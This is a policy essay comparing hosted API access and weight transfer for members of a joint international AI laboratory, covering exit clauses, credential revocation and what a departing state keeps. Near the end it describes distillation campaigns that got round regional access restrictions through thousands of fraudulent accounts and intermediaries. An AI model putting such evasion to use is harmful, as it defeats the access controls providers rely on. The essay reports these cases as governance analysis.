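# Hosted access instead of model weights for members of a joint AI laboratory

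## What is a joint AI laboratory, and why does it matter what members keep when they leave?

A joint AI laboratory is a project in which several states pay for and oversee the development of advanced AI under an agreement between them. Suppose two members, A and B, leave on the same day. During its membership, A received a copy of the laboratory's best model, which it runs in a government data centre. B used the same model for the same kinds of work, but the laboratory ran it, and B's ministries and companies sent their requests over the internet.

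The next morning, A's civil servants log in and the model works as before. A has lost its vote, its claim on later models and the help of the laboratory's engineers, but it can go on using the model, altering it or passing it to others for as long as it has chips and electricity. B's software gets an error message because B has lost access to the model. B keeps the reports and code the model has already produced and the staff who learned to work with it, and it can look for a substitute. That substitute need not be bad, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best freely downloadable models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. B drops back a few months if the laboratory is only level with the leading companies, and much further if it is far ahead of them.

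In December 2026 seven European countries launched a project of this kind, the non-profit European Future AI Lab in Paris. *Intelligence artificielle* (Libnanews, 2026) reported public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years for the project. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as more than €1 billion and the expected start of work as the second quarter of 2027. One aim is to rely less on American and Chinese providers. Governments that join for that reason will want to know how much they would then rely on the laboratory.

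### What a member can receive

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Developers set the weights through training. They run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly. They repeat this for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Training a leading model costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

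Running the finished model is a separate job that costs far less than training it. The chips load the weights, convert a request into numbers and calculate an answer piece by piece, without changing the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can therefore run the model without the data, researchers or money that went into training it. The file is also small. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

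Weight transfer means that the laboratory gives a member the file containing the model's weights. Under hosted access, the file stays on computers run by the laboratory or its contractor, and members use the model through an application programming interface (API), the channel that carries requests from a user's software to the model and answers back. The laboratory's server checks the credential sent with each request, runs the model and returns the answer, so the member never receives the weights. If the host also sets rules on who may use the model and for what, and monitors whether users follow them, specialists call this structured access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) leaves the choice open for a project led by the United States. Users could get API access centrally, or licensed companies and agencies in each member state could receive the weights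 and run the service themselves.

### Stopping a service and recovering a copy

The laboratory can end B's access by revoking B's credentials on its servers. It needs nobody's cooperation and can confirm immediately that the revocation worked. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, lists this among several powers that a host retains, along with updating safety filters, monitoring patterns of use and shutting the system down. Once users have downloaded the weights, they can copy, modify, host and redistribute the model where the developer can't see it, and Zhang calls such a release irreversible.

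Zhang is writing about public downloads. Giving a copy to one government under a confidentiality clause is a narrower step, because the laboratory knows who holds the copy, and the holder is bound by treaty and has a reputation to protect. But the laboratory still loses its technical controls, because they all depended on it running the model.

A could return its copy on a drive and sign a declaration that it had wiped everything else, but the laboratory could not check the declaration. Cryptographers have studied this problem for encrypted messages. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) imagine a recipient who wants to convince the sender that he has deleted what she sent him. With ordinary digital data he cannot, because he may have kept a copy that is as good as the original. *Proving Erasure* (2019) makes the same point about a server that stores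 someone else's data: its owner can never prove that no secret backup exists, because copying is undetectable. Inspectors could search A's data centres, and an informant might reveal a hidden copy, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence because a copy is small enough to fit in a pocket.

Quantum physics offers an exception of a sort, because nobody can in general copy a quantum state. In one family of deletion schemes, the sender encodes a message in many particles, prepares some of them differently to serve as checks, and conceals which are which. To produce a valid proof of deletion, the recipient has to measure practically all of the particles in the way that suits the checks, which destroys the message. But this protects only a message that the recipient has not yet unlocked, and a member state that has been running a model on ordinary chips has already unlocked the weights.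 Under a related idea, secure software leasing, the user would run a program that stays in quantum form throughout. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the overhead for the deletion schemes to four qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) per bit of data. A trillion weights of 16 bits each would still need 64 trillion qubits, which is far beyond any existing machine.

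### The right to leave

This matters mainly because treaties commonly let members leave. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members ordinarily cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal provision, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Drafters who want members to be able to leave therefore include a withdrawal provision.

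For AI, the most developed example is Article XV of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The agreement would halt work towards AI that far surpasses humans, and its members would not build anything jointly. But its exit clause covers what a departing state may take with it, a question that a laboratory's founders would also face.

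Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" related to the agreement have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, help the treaty's technical body and the members of its Executive Council certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. This includes giving up every cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, along with assets such as advanced chip-making equipment. The party must either permanently disable these or send them abroad, into control that the Council approves. If credible evidence later shows that the state is working towards superintelligence, the remaining parties may take "Protective Actions" against it, such as sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips or military strikes. Under the draft, these are a last resort,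 and except in emergencies the parties should try sanctions and similar pressure first.

The "supreme interests" formula is old. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it in the START and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties during the notice period go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. Supervision of those duties is also unsettled. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives the task to an international agency under a council of 15 states. In the later draft, the Council starts with only the United States and China as members. This would change who decides whether any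 other state that wanted to leave had met its obligations.

Article XV covers hardware, which inspectors can find and count, and contains no procedure for returning a model file. If a joint laboratory that had transferred its weights adopted the same clause, A would keep its copy of the model but lose the hardware needed to serve a whole country with it. A might still be able to run the model on a small scale. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster exempt from the removal duty, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to load a trillion weights compressed to one byte each and answer a small number of users.

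Researchers also disagree about how much notice a member should give before leaving. Finke recommends four months, reasoning that a party must be able to respond if an outside state suddenly acquires the chips to catch up, and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Four months would be fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other scholars have compared. Scher and colleagues want a year, to allow time for certification. In a joint laboratory, a long notice period would give a member with hosted access time to arrange a replacement, but it would also give a member with the weights time to hide copies.

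Finke's reason for allowing exit is that a government's view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than its view of most treaty subjects, so governments will prefer agreements that leave a plausible way out. Members are also more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. Scher and colleagues accept a right to withdraw but argue that it needs barriers, because if one state left to race ahead, others could follow. They concede that effective barriers are hard to create. North Korea, for example, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite Security Council sanctions.

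Governments can impose sanctions only after a state has left or broken the rules, and they must agree on them and bear part of the cost. A recallable benefit, meaning one the laboratory can stop supplying in those cases, avoids most of that difficulty. The member knows in advance what it would lose, and the laboratory can act alone, without inspecting or seizing anything. A copy of the model weights is a good reason to join, but it gives a member no further reason to stay once the laboratory has delivered it.

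The difference between A and B may be smaller than it seems, because both lose access to the laboratory's future models when they leave. Under hosting, B also loses the present model. The size of that loss depends on how much better the model is than the best alternative, and on the trouble of switching. If the laboratory were level with the leading companies and Epoch AI's four-month lag persisted, anyone could soon download a rough equal of A's copy for free. Members would then have more reason to stay for the next model than for access to the current one. Hosting strongly deters members from leaving when the laboratory is well ahead of every publicly available model, or when a member has built its hospitals and tax offices around a service that it cannot quickly replace.

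### Deterring exit, preventing misuse, preventing theft

One purpose of keeping the weights in the laboratory is to discourage members from leaving. Two others are often confused with it: preventing misuse, such as a user getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and preventing spies, criminals or insiders from stealing the weights. Each requires different measures. To discourage members from leaving, the laboratory only needs to be able to stop a service they would miss. Preventing misuse requires seeing or filtering what users ask, and preventing theft requires guarding the computers and the people who work on them.

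An arrangement can therefore do well on one count and badly on another. Members might insist, quite reasonably, that the laboratory not read their ministries' requests. The laboratory could still cut them off on the day they left, but it would have little chance of noticing that one of them was designing a weapon. Or the laboratory might place copies of the model with licensed national hosts that screen every request. Screening could stop much misuse by the public, but it would not stop a host's own government from seizing the copy when the country left the laboratory.

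Security against theft is separate from security against departing members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* requires its project to resist espionage by states, but would allow weight transfer if the information system were secure enough. Such a system might keep out every foreign intelligence service and still leave a complete copy of the weights in a state that later withdraws. Poor security would also ruin the deterrent to leaving, because a member that has stolen the weights no longer needs hosted access.

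The prospect of losing access discourages B from leaving, but it also makes joining risky. The laboratory can stop the service as easily after a quarrel with the government that hosts its computers as after a breach of the rules, and B would lose the same access either way. More valuable access gives members a stronger reason to stay, but a careful government will also ask for more before it agrees to depend on it.

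## What have proposals for joint laboratories offered their members?

Before joining a joint laboratory, a government would want to know who holds the weights, who may use the model, what the government could get by staying outside and what it would keep if it left. Researchers have published several plans since 2023, and most answer the first three questions at least in outline. None of the five compared below sets terms for a member's access, or for its copy of the model, after it leaves.

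The proposals are motivated by different concerns. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge wants the United States and its democratic allies to build frontier AI together, with a clear lead over their rivals. The philosopher William MacAskill is more concerned that a single country could control AI that far surpasses humans. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation that the United States and other countries founded in 1964. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

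In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) fear that humans could lose control of advanced AI, so they propose allowing only one facility in the world to develop it. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that could bring advanced AI to countries underserved by the market. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) write for "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have good researchers and some computing power but cannot on their own keep up with the United States and China.

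| Plan | Who holds the weights | Who may use the model | What outsiders get | Terms for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield: US-led allied partnership | The partnership, or licensed companies and agencies in member states | Users in member states, with the greatest access for the United States | Undecided for poorer countries; rivals stay out | Allies may withdraw; no terms for copies |
| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | The project, in encrypted parts spread among the founders | Members, and outsiders in good standing | API access, AI trade and some profits if in good standing; otherwise no AI trade | No withdrawal article |
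| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | One secure facility | The facility's researchers; members receive results and perhaps, later, safe systems | No advanced AI chips | None |
| Ho and colleagues: Frontier AI Collaborative | The Collaborative or its company partners, with limits on moving weights | Members, especially underserved societies | Unclear; membership may require joining a safety regime | None |
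| Abecassis and colleagues: bridge-power partnership | The founders would decide | Members, with guaranteed and cheap access | Possible research partnerships | None |

### One central service or many licensed copies

Belfield's model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35. The United States leads that programme and its allies share the cost, in tiers that differ in how much each member pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets access. Belfield expects an AI partnership to work similarly. The United States would probably consult the other members but make the decisions itself. The computers would be in the United States, where its national security agencies would protect them, and the United States would have the greatest access to the resulting AI.

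In a pilot project, the partners would buy a leading cluster of AI chips and train a frontier model on it. Belfield does not choose between the two options mentioned earlier for supplying members. He says Option 1, central API access, would improve information security and lower the risk that someone steals or misuses the model.

Under Option 2, licensed entities in each member country would receive the weights. They could fine-tune the model (train it further for particular uses) and offer API access in their own countries. Belfield considers this option because members may want the weights themselves, and because running the model in several places could be more efficient and give users faster answers.

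Belfield compares Option 2 with the supply of nuclear fuel. A central plant enriches uranium to the low level that power stations need and ships it to them securely. Nobody can make a bomb directly from low-enriched uranium, but a state could enrich it further or extract plutonium from the spent fuel. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore check that power stations do not divert either material. The training cluster corresponds to the enrichment plant, and the licensed entities correspond to the power stations. A new international AI agency, like the IAEA, would oversee the partnership, the transfer of weights and the licensed entities. It would look for unauthorised copying and for fine-tuning that gave the model dangerous abilities.

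The comparison between nuclear fuel and model weights works well for licensing and transport, but less well after delivery. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count fuel rods, so a diversion leaves a gap in the accounts. Copying a model leaves no such gap because the original stays in place. Most reactors also need new fuel every year or two, so a supplier can pressure a customer by withholding the next delivery. Weights do not run out, so the closest equivalent would be withholding the next model.

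Nuclear suppliers can also reserve the right to demand material and equipment back. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires most American agreements on civil nuclear cooperation to include this right, for instance if the other country tests a nuclear device. The country might refuse, but if it complied, inspectors could count what it returned. Returning a drive of model weights would not show that a laboratory member had kept no copies.

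Option 2 could also give members the hardware to run their copies. After buying newer chips, the partnership could sell or transfer the old ones to licensed entities in member states. A member might then have a recent model, some of the chips that trained it, and staff experienced in adapting it. This is a generous offer, and it would leave the partnership with little to withhold from members except future models and chips.

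### Keeping the weights from the host

The United States controls the original model under either of Belfield's options, while MacAskill's design is meant to prevent this. He worries that the United States could take over the project's data centres once they had produced AGI, so he proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part, if this is technically feasible. No founder could then unlock the model alone. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the centres.

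Forethought's proposal lists nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill includes because the chip industry depends on them. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares and accepting the rules.

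Releasing a model's weights is one of the "major decisions" that need a two-thirds majority, along with deploying a model and amending the treaty. MacAskill does not distinguish between publishing the weights and giving a copy to one member, so a member that wanted its own copy would seem to need the same majority.

It is doubtful how much of this the United States would accept. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly would not accept the kill switches. He offers a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. The plain-English draft treaty at the end of the note leaves out the kill switches and the encrypted parts, which are the main protections MacAskill intends for member governments.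 It makes the project the owner of its models and divides the computing power between the United States and other founders, but has no rule on who holds the weights.

MAGIC would restrict access much further. Hausenloy and colleagues want the facility to keep sensitive systems disconnected from outside networks, which would rule out an ordinary API for them. Researchers would undergo strict background checks, work in separate compartments, and be barred from taking similar jobs after leaving. The facility would vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries.

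Most members would receive the facility's output, at least at first. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to begin with scientific results from specialised systems, such as advances on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or a cure for cancer. If general-purpose systems later proved safe, member states might deploy them and share the economic gains. A state that left could go on making a drug that the facility had discovered, since a formula is as hard to take back as a set of weights. But it could not use the formula to discover the next drug, because the more general capability would remain at the facility.

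Many useful applications need more than finished results, and Ho and colleagues give this as one reason for a Collaborative. They say companies may restrict access to their models to stop competitors from imitating them, which can prevent others from developing socially valuable uses. But they also worry about spreading dangerous technology, since users might imitate a widely deployed model and thieves might copy its weights from the systems that serve it. The Collaborative would therefore need controls, including restrictions on moving weights, and its members would have to understand that these could reduce what they got from it. Ho and colleagues leave open whether an organisation can balance wider access against these risks.

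### What membership adds

MacAskill's draft treaty does not give members access to more capable models than non-member countries in good standing can use, although members would help decide which models the project makes available. Those non-members can buy API access to the available models, trade in products developed with AI, and receive some of the profits. Members get all of this, plus a return on their investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips such as Nvidia's H100 or better.

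To remain in good standing, a country must not attack a member, and must verifiably not have tried to train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's permission. Members also need permission to exceed that limit, so leaving the project would not give a country much more freedom to build its own AI. A former member that kept to the limit could presumably keep using the project's models as an ordinary customer, but it would lose its votes, its right to buy chips and perhaps its investment.

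Forethought explicitly describes the benefits of good standing as an enforcement mechanism. MacAskill wants countries to keep to minimum safety standards even if they do not want to join. Countries would lose access for dangerous behaviour, and leaving would not in itself count as dangerous. This would appeal to a careful government, because leaving peacefully would not give the project a reason to switch off the software in the country's hospitals. But it also means that the threat of losing access gives members little reason to stay.

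Abecassis and colleagues offer members "guaranteed, cheap access" to the models they develop together. The guarantee is central to their case because they want bridge powers to escape dependence on American and Chinese providers that could degrade a service or cut it off. For the same reason, they would minimise the partnership's use of computers that are in non-member states or belong to foreign companies. In an endnote, they leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these options. They assume licensing for illustration but don't specify whether a licence would include a copy of the weights.

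The guarantee would be strongest if a licence came with a copy of the model. If the laboratory ran the model centrally, the guarantee would be only as strong as the rules and institutions behind it. Access might also be unequal. One arrangement considered is based on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where members contribute in proportion to their means. In the AI version, licensing rights and access could depend on how much money, computing power, data or talent each member supplied.

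Abecassis and colleagues argue that a multinational project would be less likely than a single state to withhold its technology. A single state faces few internal obstacles to restricting access, whereas a group of states with different interests would find a blanket restriction harder to sustain. This seems right for restrictions that hurt many members at once. The argument is weaker for one unpopular member, because the others might easily agree on an exception.

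### What outsiders would get

Belfield leaves open whether access should extend more widely. He sees fairness as a reason to share with poorer countries, because people everywhere bear some of the risk from AI development. But he observes that international agreements often work more like deals, in which each side supplies something the other wants, and he calls for more research on what these countries could bargain with. He would exclude rivals such as China from membership because he considers the danger of espionage too great. They might receive edited results from risk assessments and safety tests, to reassure them about what the partnership was doing.

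MacAskill's proposal is more specific. It reserves 10% of the project's shares for countries in good standing, with half divided equally between countries and half according to population. Countries that lose good standing would be shut out of all AI-related trade. The difference between keeping and losing good standing is large enough that many governments might feel they had little choice but to accept the limit on training.

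Companies already decide which countries may use their models. In January 2025, OpenAI's service excluded seven members of the United Nations, including China, Russia and Iran, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). This report from the Centre for the Governance of AI covers sharing the benefits of AI more generally and does not propose a laboratory. It suggests that states at the frontier could make access conditional on joining international safety agreements. It cites as a precedent Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that promoted civil nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger from weapons.

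An outsider's position also depends on what it could build for itself. MacAskill's limit of 10^27 operations is about 50 times what Belfield estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A country outside Intelsat for AGI could therefore develop fairly capable models and remain in good standing, if it had the chips. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a ceiling of 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the GPT-4 figure. If governments enforced that, an outsider would have almost no alternative of its own, which would make the facility's results more valuable to it.

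Several of these plans rely mainly on chips to put pressure on states. Under MAGIC, members would block exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-signatories and to signatories that broke the rules. MacAskill would let only members buy frontier chips. Belfield proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement, under which states that rejected international oversight could not import the most advanced chips. He also describes access to chips as a key incentive to take part in the partnership.

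Like transferred weights, chips that a country has already received keep working after an export ban, so the ban affects a departing member only gradually, as its hardware wears out or falls behind. Belfield discusses one way to speed this up: manufacturers could add a component that slows or stops the chip unless another party regularly sends digitally signed approval. Access to working hardware could then be withdrawn, but engineers would first have to develop the feature without making the chips too expensive or insecure.

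### Why the authors favour central control, and what happens on exit

None of these five plans recommends hosted access as a way to discourage members from leaving. To the extent that Belfield favours central API access, he does so for information security and to reduce misuse. MacAskill divides up the weights to restrain the United States, and wants strong security so that other states cannot steal them and build more advanced systems unsafely. Hausenloy and colleagues are concerned about leaks, theft and misuse, and Ho and colleagues have similar concerns about dangerous technology spreading. Abecassis and colleagues do not choose between hosting and licensing.

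Other proposals for joint laboratories also begin with safety or rivalry between states. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, have set out a design for a joint international laboratory, which PYMNTS, a business news site, describes as a response to concern about the risks of highly advanced AI. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, proposes that the United States and China build the world's best laboratory together. It argues that the leading country could let the other catch up at once by sharing its model, but neither could trust the other not to hide a better one. A service that the laboratory could switch off would suit this purpose badly, because each country would want to be sure of having the model if relations broke down, when the balance between them would matter most.

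Belfield sees the allies' ability to leave as a good thing. The allies in his partnership would have no formal power over decisions, but because they could always withdraw, the United States would have to act in ways that most of them could more or less accept. That check is stronger if an ally can leave without much harm to itself. An ally with its own copy of the model, as in Option 2, could credibly threaten to leave, while one whose government and industry relied on the American service, as in Option 1, would have to think hard before making that threat. Hosted access may therefore hold a partnership together partly by weakening the only check its junior members have.

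Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and some of their scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. They had no part in its decisions, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. He uses the example to show how differently an allied AI partnership would have to work, and expects allies and companies to insist on clear terms of access before investing. Terms for leaving would belong in the same negotiation, but he does not propose any.

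MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal article. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a member that wanted to leave would need either the consent of all the other parties or an implied right to withdraw, which could be disputed at length. The draft sets up an interim arrangement, which the members would replace within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. This interim period would include the arrival of AGI, when governments might most want a right to withdraw, though some might wait to ask for one until the permanent treaty is negotiated.

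The practical gaps are as serious as the legal one. Suppose the Netherlands decided to leave. It would own shares in the project, might host a data centre, and under MacAskill's wider design would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to a kill switch. The draft has no notice period, no procedure for buying back the shares and no rule about who would take over the data centre, so the members would have to negotiate all of this during a dispute. A departure by the United States would be much harder to manage, because half of the project's computers would be there. MacAskill designed the kill switches and divided weights to guard against a hostile takeover, and it is unclear whether the other founders could properly use them against a member that was only trying to leave.

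The members could add a withdrawal article later, since a two-thirds majority can amend the treaty. But the founders would do better to agree on one at the start, when none of them knows whether it will leave or stay. MacAskill presents the plan as unfinished, and in the version in Forethought's newsletter he adds that he has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all.

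Dennis and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem of recall, although they do not discuss members leaving a laboratory. Like Zhang, they observe that some forms of access are practically impossible to recall. They also warn that if a provider goes back on its promises, a country that had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable, and more dependent on outside help, than if it had never received them.

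Conditions attached to the benefits could make this worse. Dennis and colleagues write that restrictions on developing competing models, and requirements to use only the provider's cloud computing, could stop a country from building its own abilities. They also suggest that reliable benefits might persuade states to scale back their own AI programmes and so slow a dangerous race. A state that scaled back its programme as the other parties wanted would have the least to fall back on if they later cut it off.

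## How is hosted access withdrawn, and what does the departing state still have?

How much a cutoff harms the departing state depends on what stops working and what the state can use instead. This section first follows one request through the service during normal operation, before any dispute.

### From request to answer

Suppose the tax office in B, the member that relies on hosted access, wants help replying to a taxpayer's letter. Its software sends the letter to the laboratory over an encrypted connection, along with a credential, usually a long secret string that the laboratory issued to the tax office. The laboratory's server uses the string to find the matching account. This tells the laboratory that the request comes from the tax office, but not which official sent it, unless the tax office chooses to include that.

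The server then checks the account's permissions, which cover the models it may use, the permitted purposes, and extras such as file storage. In a joint laboratory, every account would probably be grouped under a member state, so the tax office would have access only while B did. Next, the server checks the quota, which limits how many requests an account may send per minute or how much computing it may use per month. If the founders tied each member's access to its contribution, as Abecassis and colleagues suggest they might, they would apply that rule through the quota.

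The letter then reaches the model, perhaps after a filter has screened it for signs of misuse. If the tax office has fine-tuned the model on its own correspondence, the server also loads the resulting adapter, a small set of added weights that works only with that model. The chips calculate a reply, and the server sends it back after logging the time, the account and the amount of computing used. Depending on the terms of service, the server may also store the letter and the reply. All this takes seconds, although an AI agent working on a long task may send thousands of such requests over several hours.

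Services differ in how much of a user's work they hold between requests. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 through the companies' public APIs. OpenAI's server kept the conversation and added each new message to it, while the researchers' software resent the whole conversation to Anthropic's model at every turn. A user who relies on the server to store the conversation and keeps no copies could lose it when access is cut off. The researchers avoided this risk because they had saved every request and response.

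### Closing a member's account

To cut B off, the laboratory marks B's membership as ended and revokes every credential that depends on it. If the server checks credentials on every request, B's next request fails. Many large online services save time by issuing temporary passes that stay valid for an hour or so, and a laboratory that did this would have to block those passes separately or wait for them to expire. The laboratory would also have to decide what to do about B's agents that are in the middle of a task. Stopping one halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database could do more damage than letting it finish.

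The laboratory can revoke only the credentials it issued. If a cloud company resells the service, B's ministries have accounts with that company, and the laboratory sees only the company's credential. The laboratory must tell the reseller to close B's accounts and check that it has done so. Subcontractors are harder to deal with. For example, a software firm in another member state might run B's payroll system and use the model for it under the firm's own account. The agreement has to define whether that counts as B's access, because the question can't be settled by technical means. A narrow definition would leave B with a good deal of indirect use, but a broad one would hurt companies from states that are still members.

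B has also left uploaded files, old conversations, logs and fine-tuning data on the laboratory's computers. B will want copies, and will want the laboratory to delete its own. The laboratory cannot prove that it has erased B's tax records, for the same reason that A, the member with its own copy of the model, cannot prove that it has erased the weights. B's adapters matter less, because B can't use them without the model, even if the agreement says that B owns them. The fine-tuning data is worth more, because B can use it to adapt another model.

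Finally, the laboratory has to watch for B regaining access through other people's accounts. Companies that restrict access by country have found such evasion difficult to prevent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese AI developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, despite its regional restrictions. A determined government could probably keep some access for a research team or an intelligence agency, but it could hardly run its hospitals that way, since the accounts might close on any day and doctors would be sending patients' records through an unknown intermediary. Evasion therefore weakens a cutoff more as a protection against misuse than as a deterrent to leaving.

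### Technical control and contractual control

The idea of structured access, or hosting with rules and monitoring, comes from Toby Shevlane. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* starts from a dilemma for AI companies. A company that publishes a model cannot see or stop harmful uses, but if it keeps the model to itself, outside researchers cannot study it and the public gets no benefit.

Shevlane's main example of a middle course is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. OpenAI kept the weights, and researchers sent text to the model through an API. Companies needed OpenAI's approval to build GPT-3 into their products, and the rules prohibited some applications, such as targeted political advertising. OpenAI could monitor use and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Shevlane connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that nobody can reverse a technology's effects by the time they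 become apparent. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw access or restrict what the model may do if it discovers serious harm.

Shevlane was concerned with misuse and does not discuss states leaving a partnership, but the ability to narrow access would be useful there too. A laboratory in dispute with B could reduce B's quota, move it to an older model, or close its research accounts while keeping its hospitals connected. A graduated penalty is easier to match to the offence, and members may be more willing to apply it. Shevlane also notes that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 were acceptable, and suggests that a trusted neutral party could make such decisions instead. Member governments would presumably care more than software companies do about who decides.

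OpenAI had taken a different approach with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million weights to about 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news and spam (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Meanwhile, it gave early access to four research organisations: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. These partners received the model under a legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both.

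The agreement allowed a partner to use the model only for approved internal research. The partner could not pass the model on or use it commercially. The partner had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any paper for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The agreement ended automatically with the evaluation period, and either side could end it sooner with 30 days' written notice. OpenAI's published summary of the terms lists no technical means of disabling a partner's copy and no check that the partner had deleted it.

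OpenAI was relying on the law and on its partners' good behaviour. The agreement put no limit on a partner's liability, which is a serious matter for a university because a court can order it to pay damages. A university also has a reason to behave well because its researchers will want early access to the next model. Both considerations matter less to a government that is leaving a joint laboratory, because other states cannot easily take it to court and it has already decided to do without the next model.

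While OpenAI was still holding back the largest version, a group at Brown University published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results. After OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, any partner that had secretly kept its copy had nothing the public could not download.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a host can correct a flaw for all its users at once, while a fix for a downloadable model works only where users install it. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, produced the framework jointly. A state that left with a copy of the laboratory's model would be worse off than the users the framework describes, because the laboratory would have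 no reason to send it fixes.

### What B keeps

After a cutoff, B cannot ask the model anything new, but it keeps whatever the model has already produced. In the tractor experiment, for example, the two hosted models wrote the weights of a neural network that steers a real tractor, in four sessions on 7 November 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic had closed the researchers' accounts the next day, the network could still have steered the tractor. But the researchers would have needed another AI model or a good deal of their own work to get a controller for a different machine.

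Software that programmers wrote with the model's help will also keep running, as long as it does not call the model while it runs. If B's tax office used the model to write an ordinary program that sorts letters by keyword, that program will still work after the cutoff, whereas a system that sends every letter to the model will stop sorting them. A government worried about losing access can choose ordinary programs where they work well enough, although its programmers will then have to maintain code they may not fully understand.

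A departing state also keeps what it discovered with the model. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit software flaws by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A defender who later lost access would still know about the flaws it had found, and the software it had repaired would stay repaired, but it would need a model again to check new software.

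B's staff also keep their skills. People who have learned which tasks to give an AI system, how to break them up and how to check the results can apply most of this to another model, though they will have to retest instructions they wrote for the old one.

None of this gives B a model that can answer new questions, but distillation might. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. The technique is common and legitimate, as Anthropic notes, and leading companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers. But anyone who can use a hosted model can collect its answers, whether or not the host agrees.

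The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found were part of campaigns of this kind. A later report by three American government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a larger effort. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and attributes to them millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. Some of this traffic went through third parties. The agencies say distillation is at the core of these companies' development strategy and has significantly shortened their development times and cut their costs.

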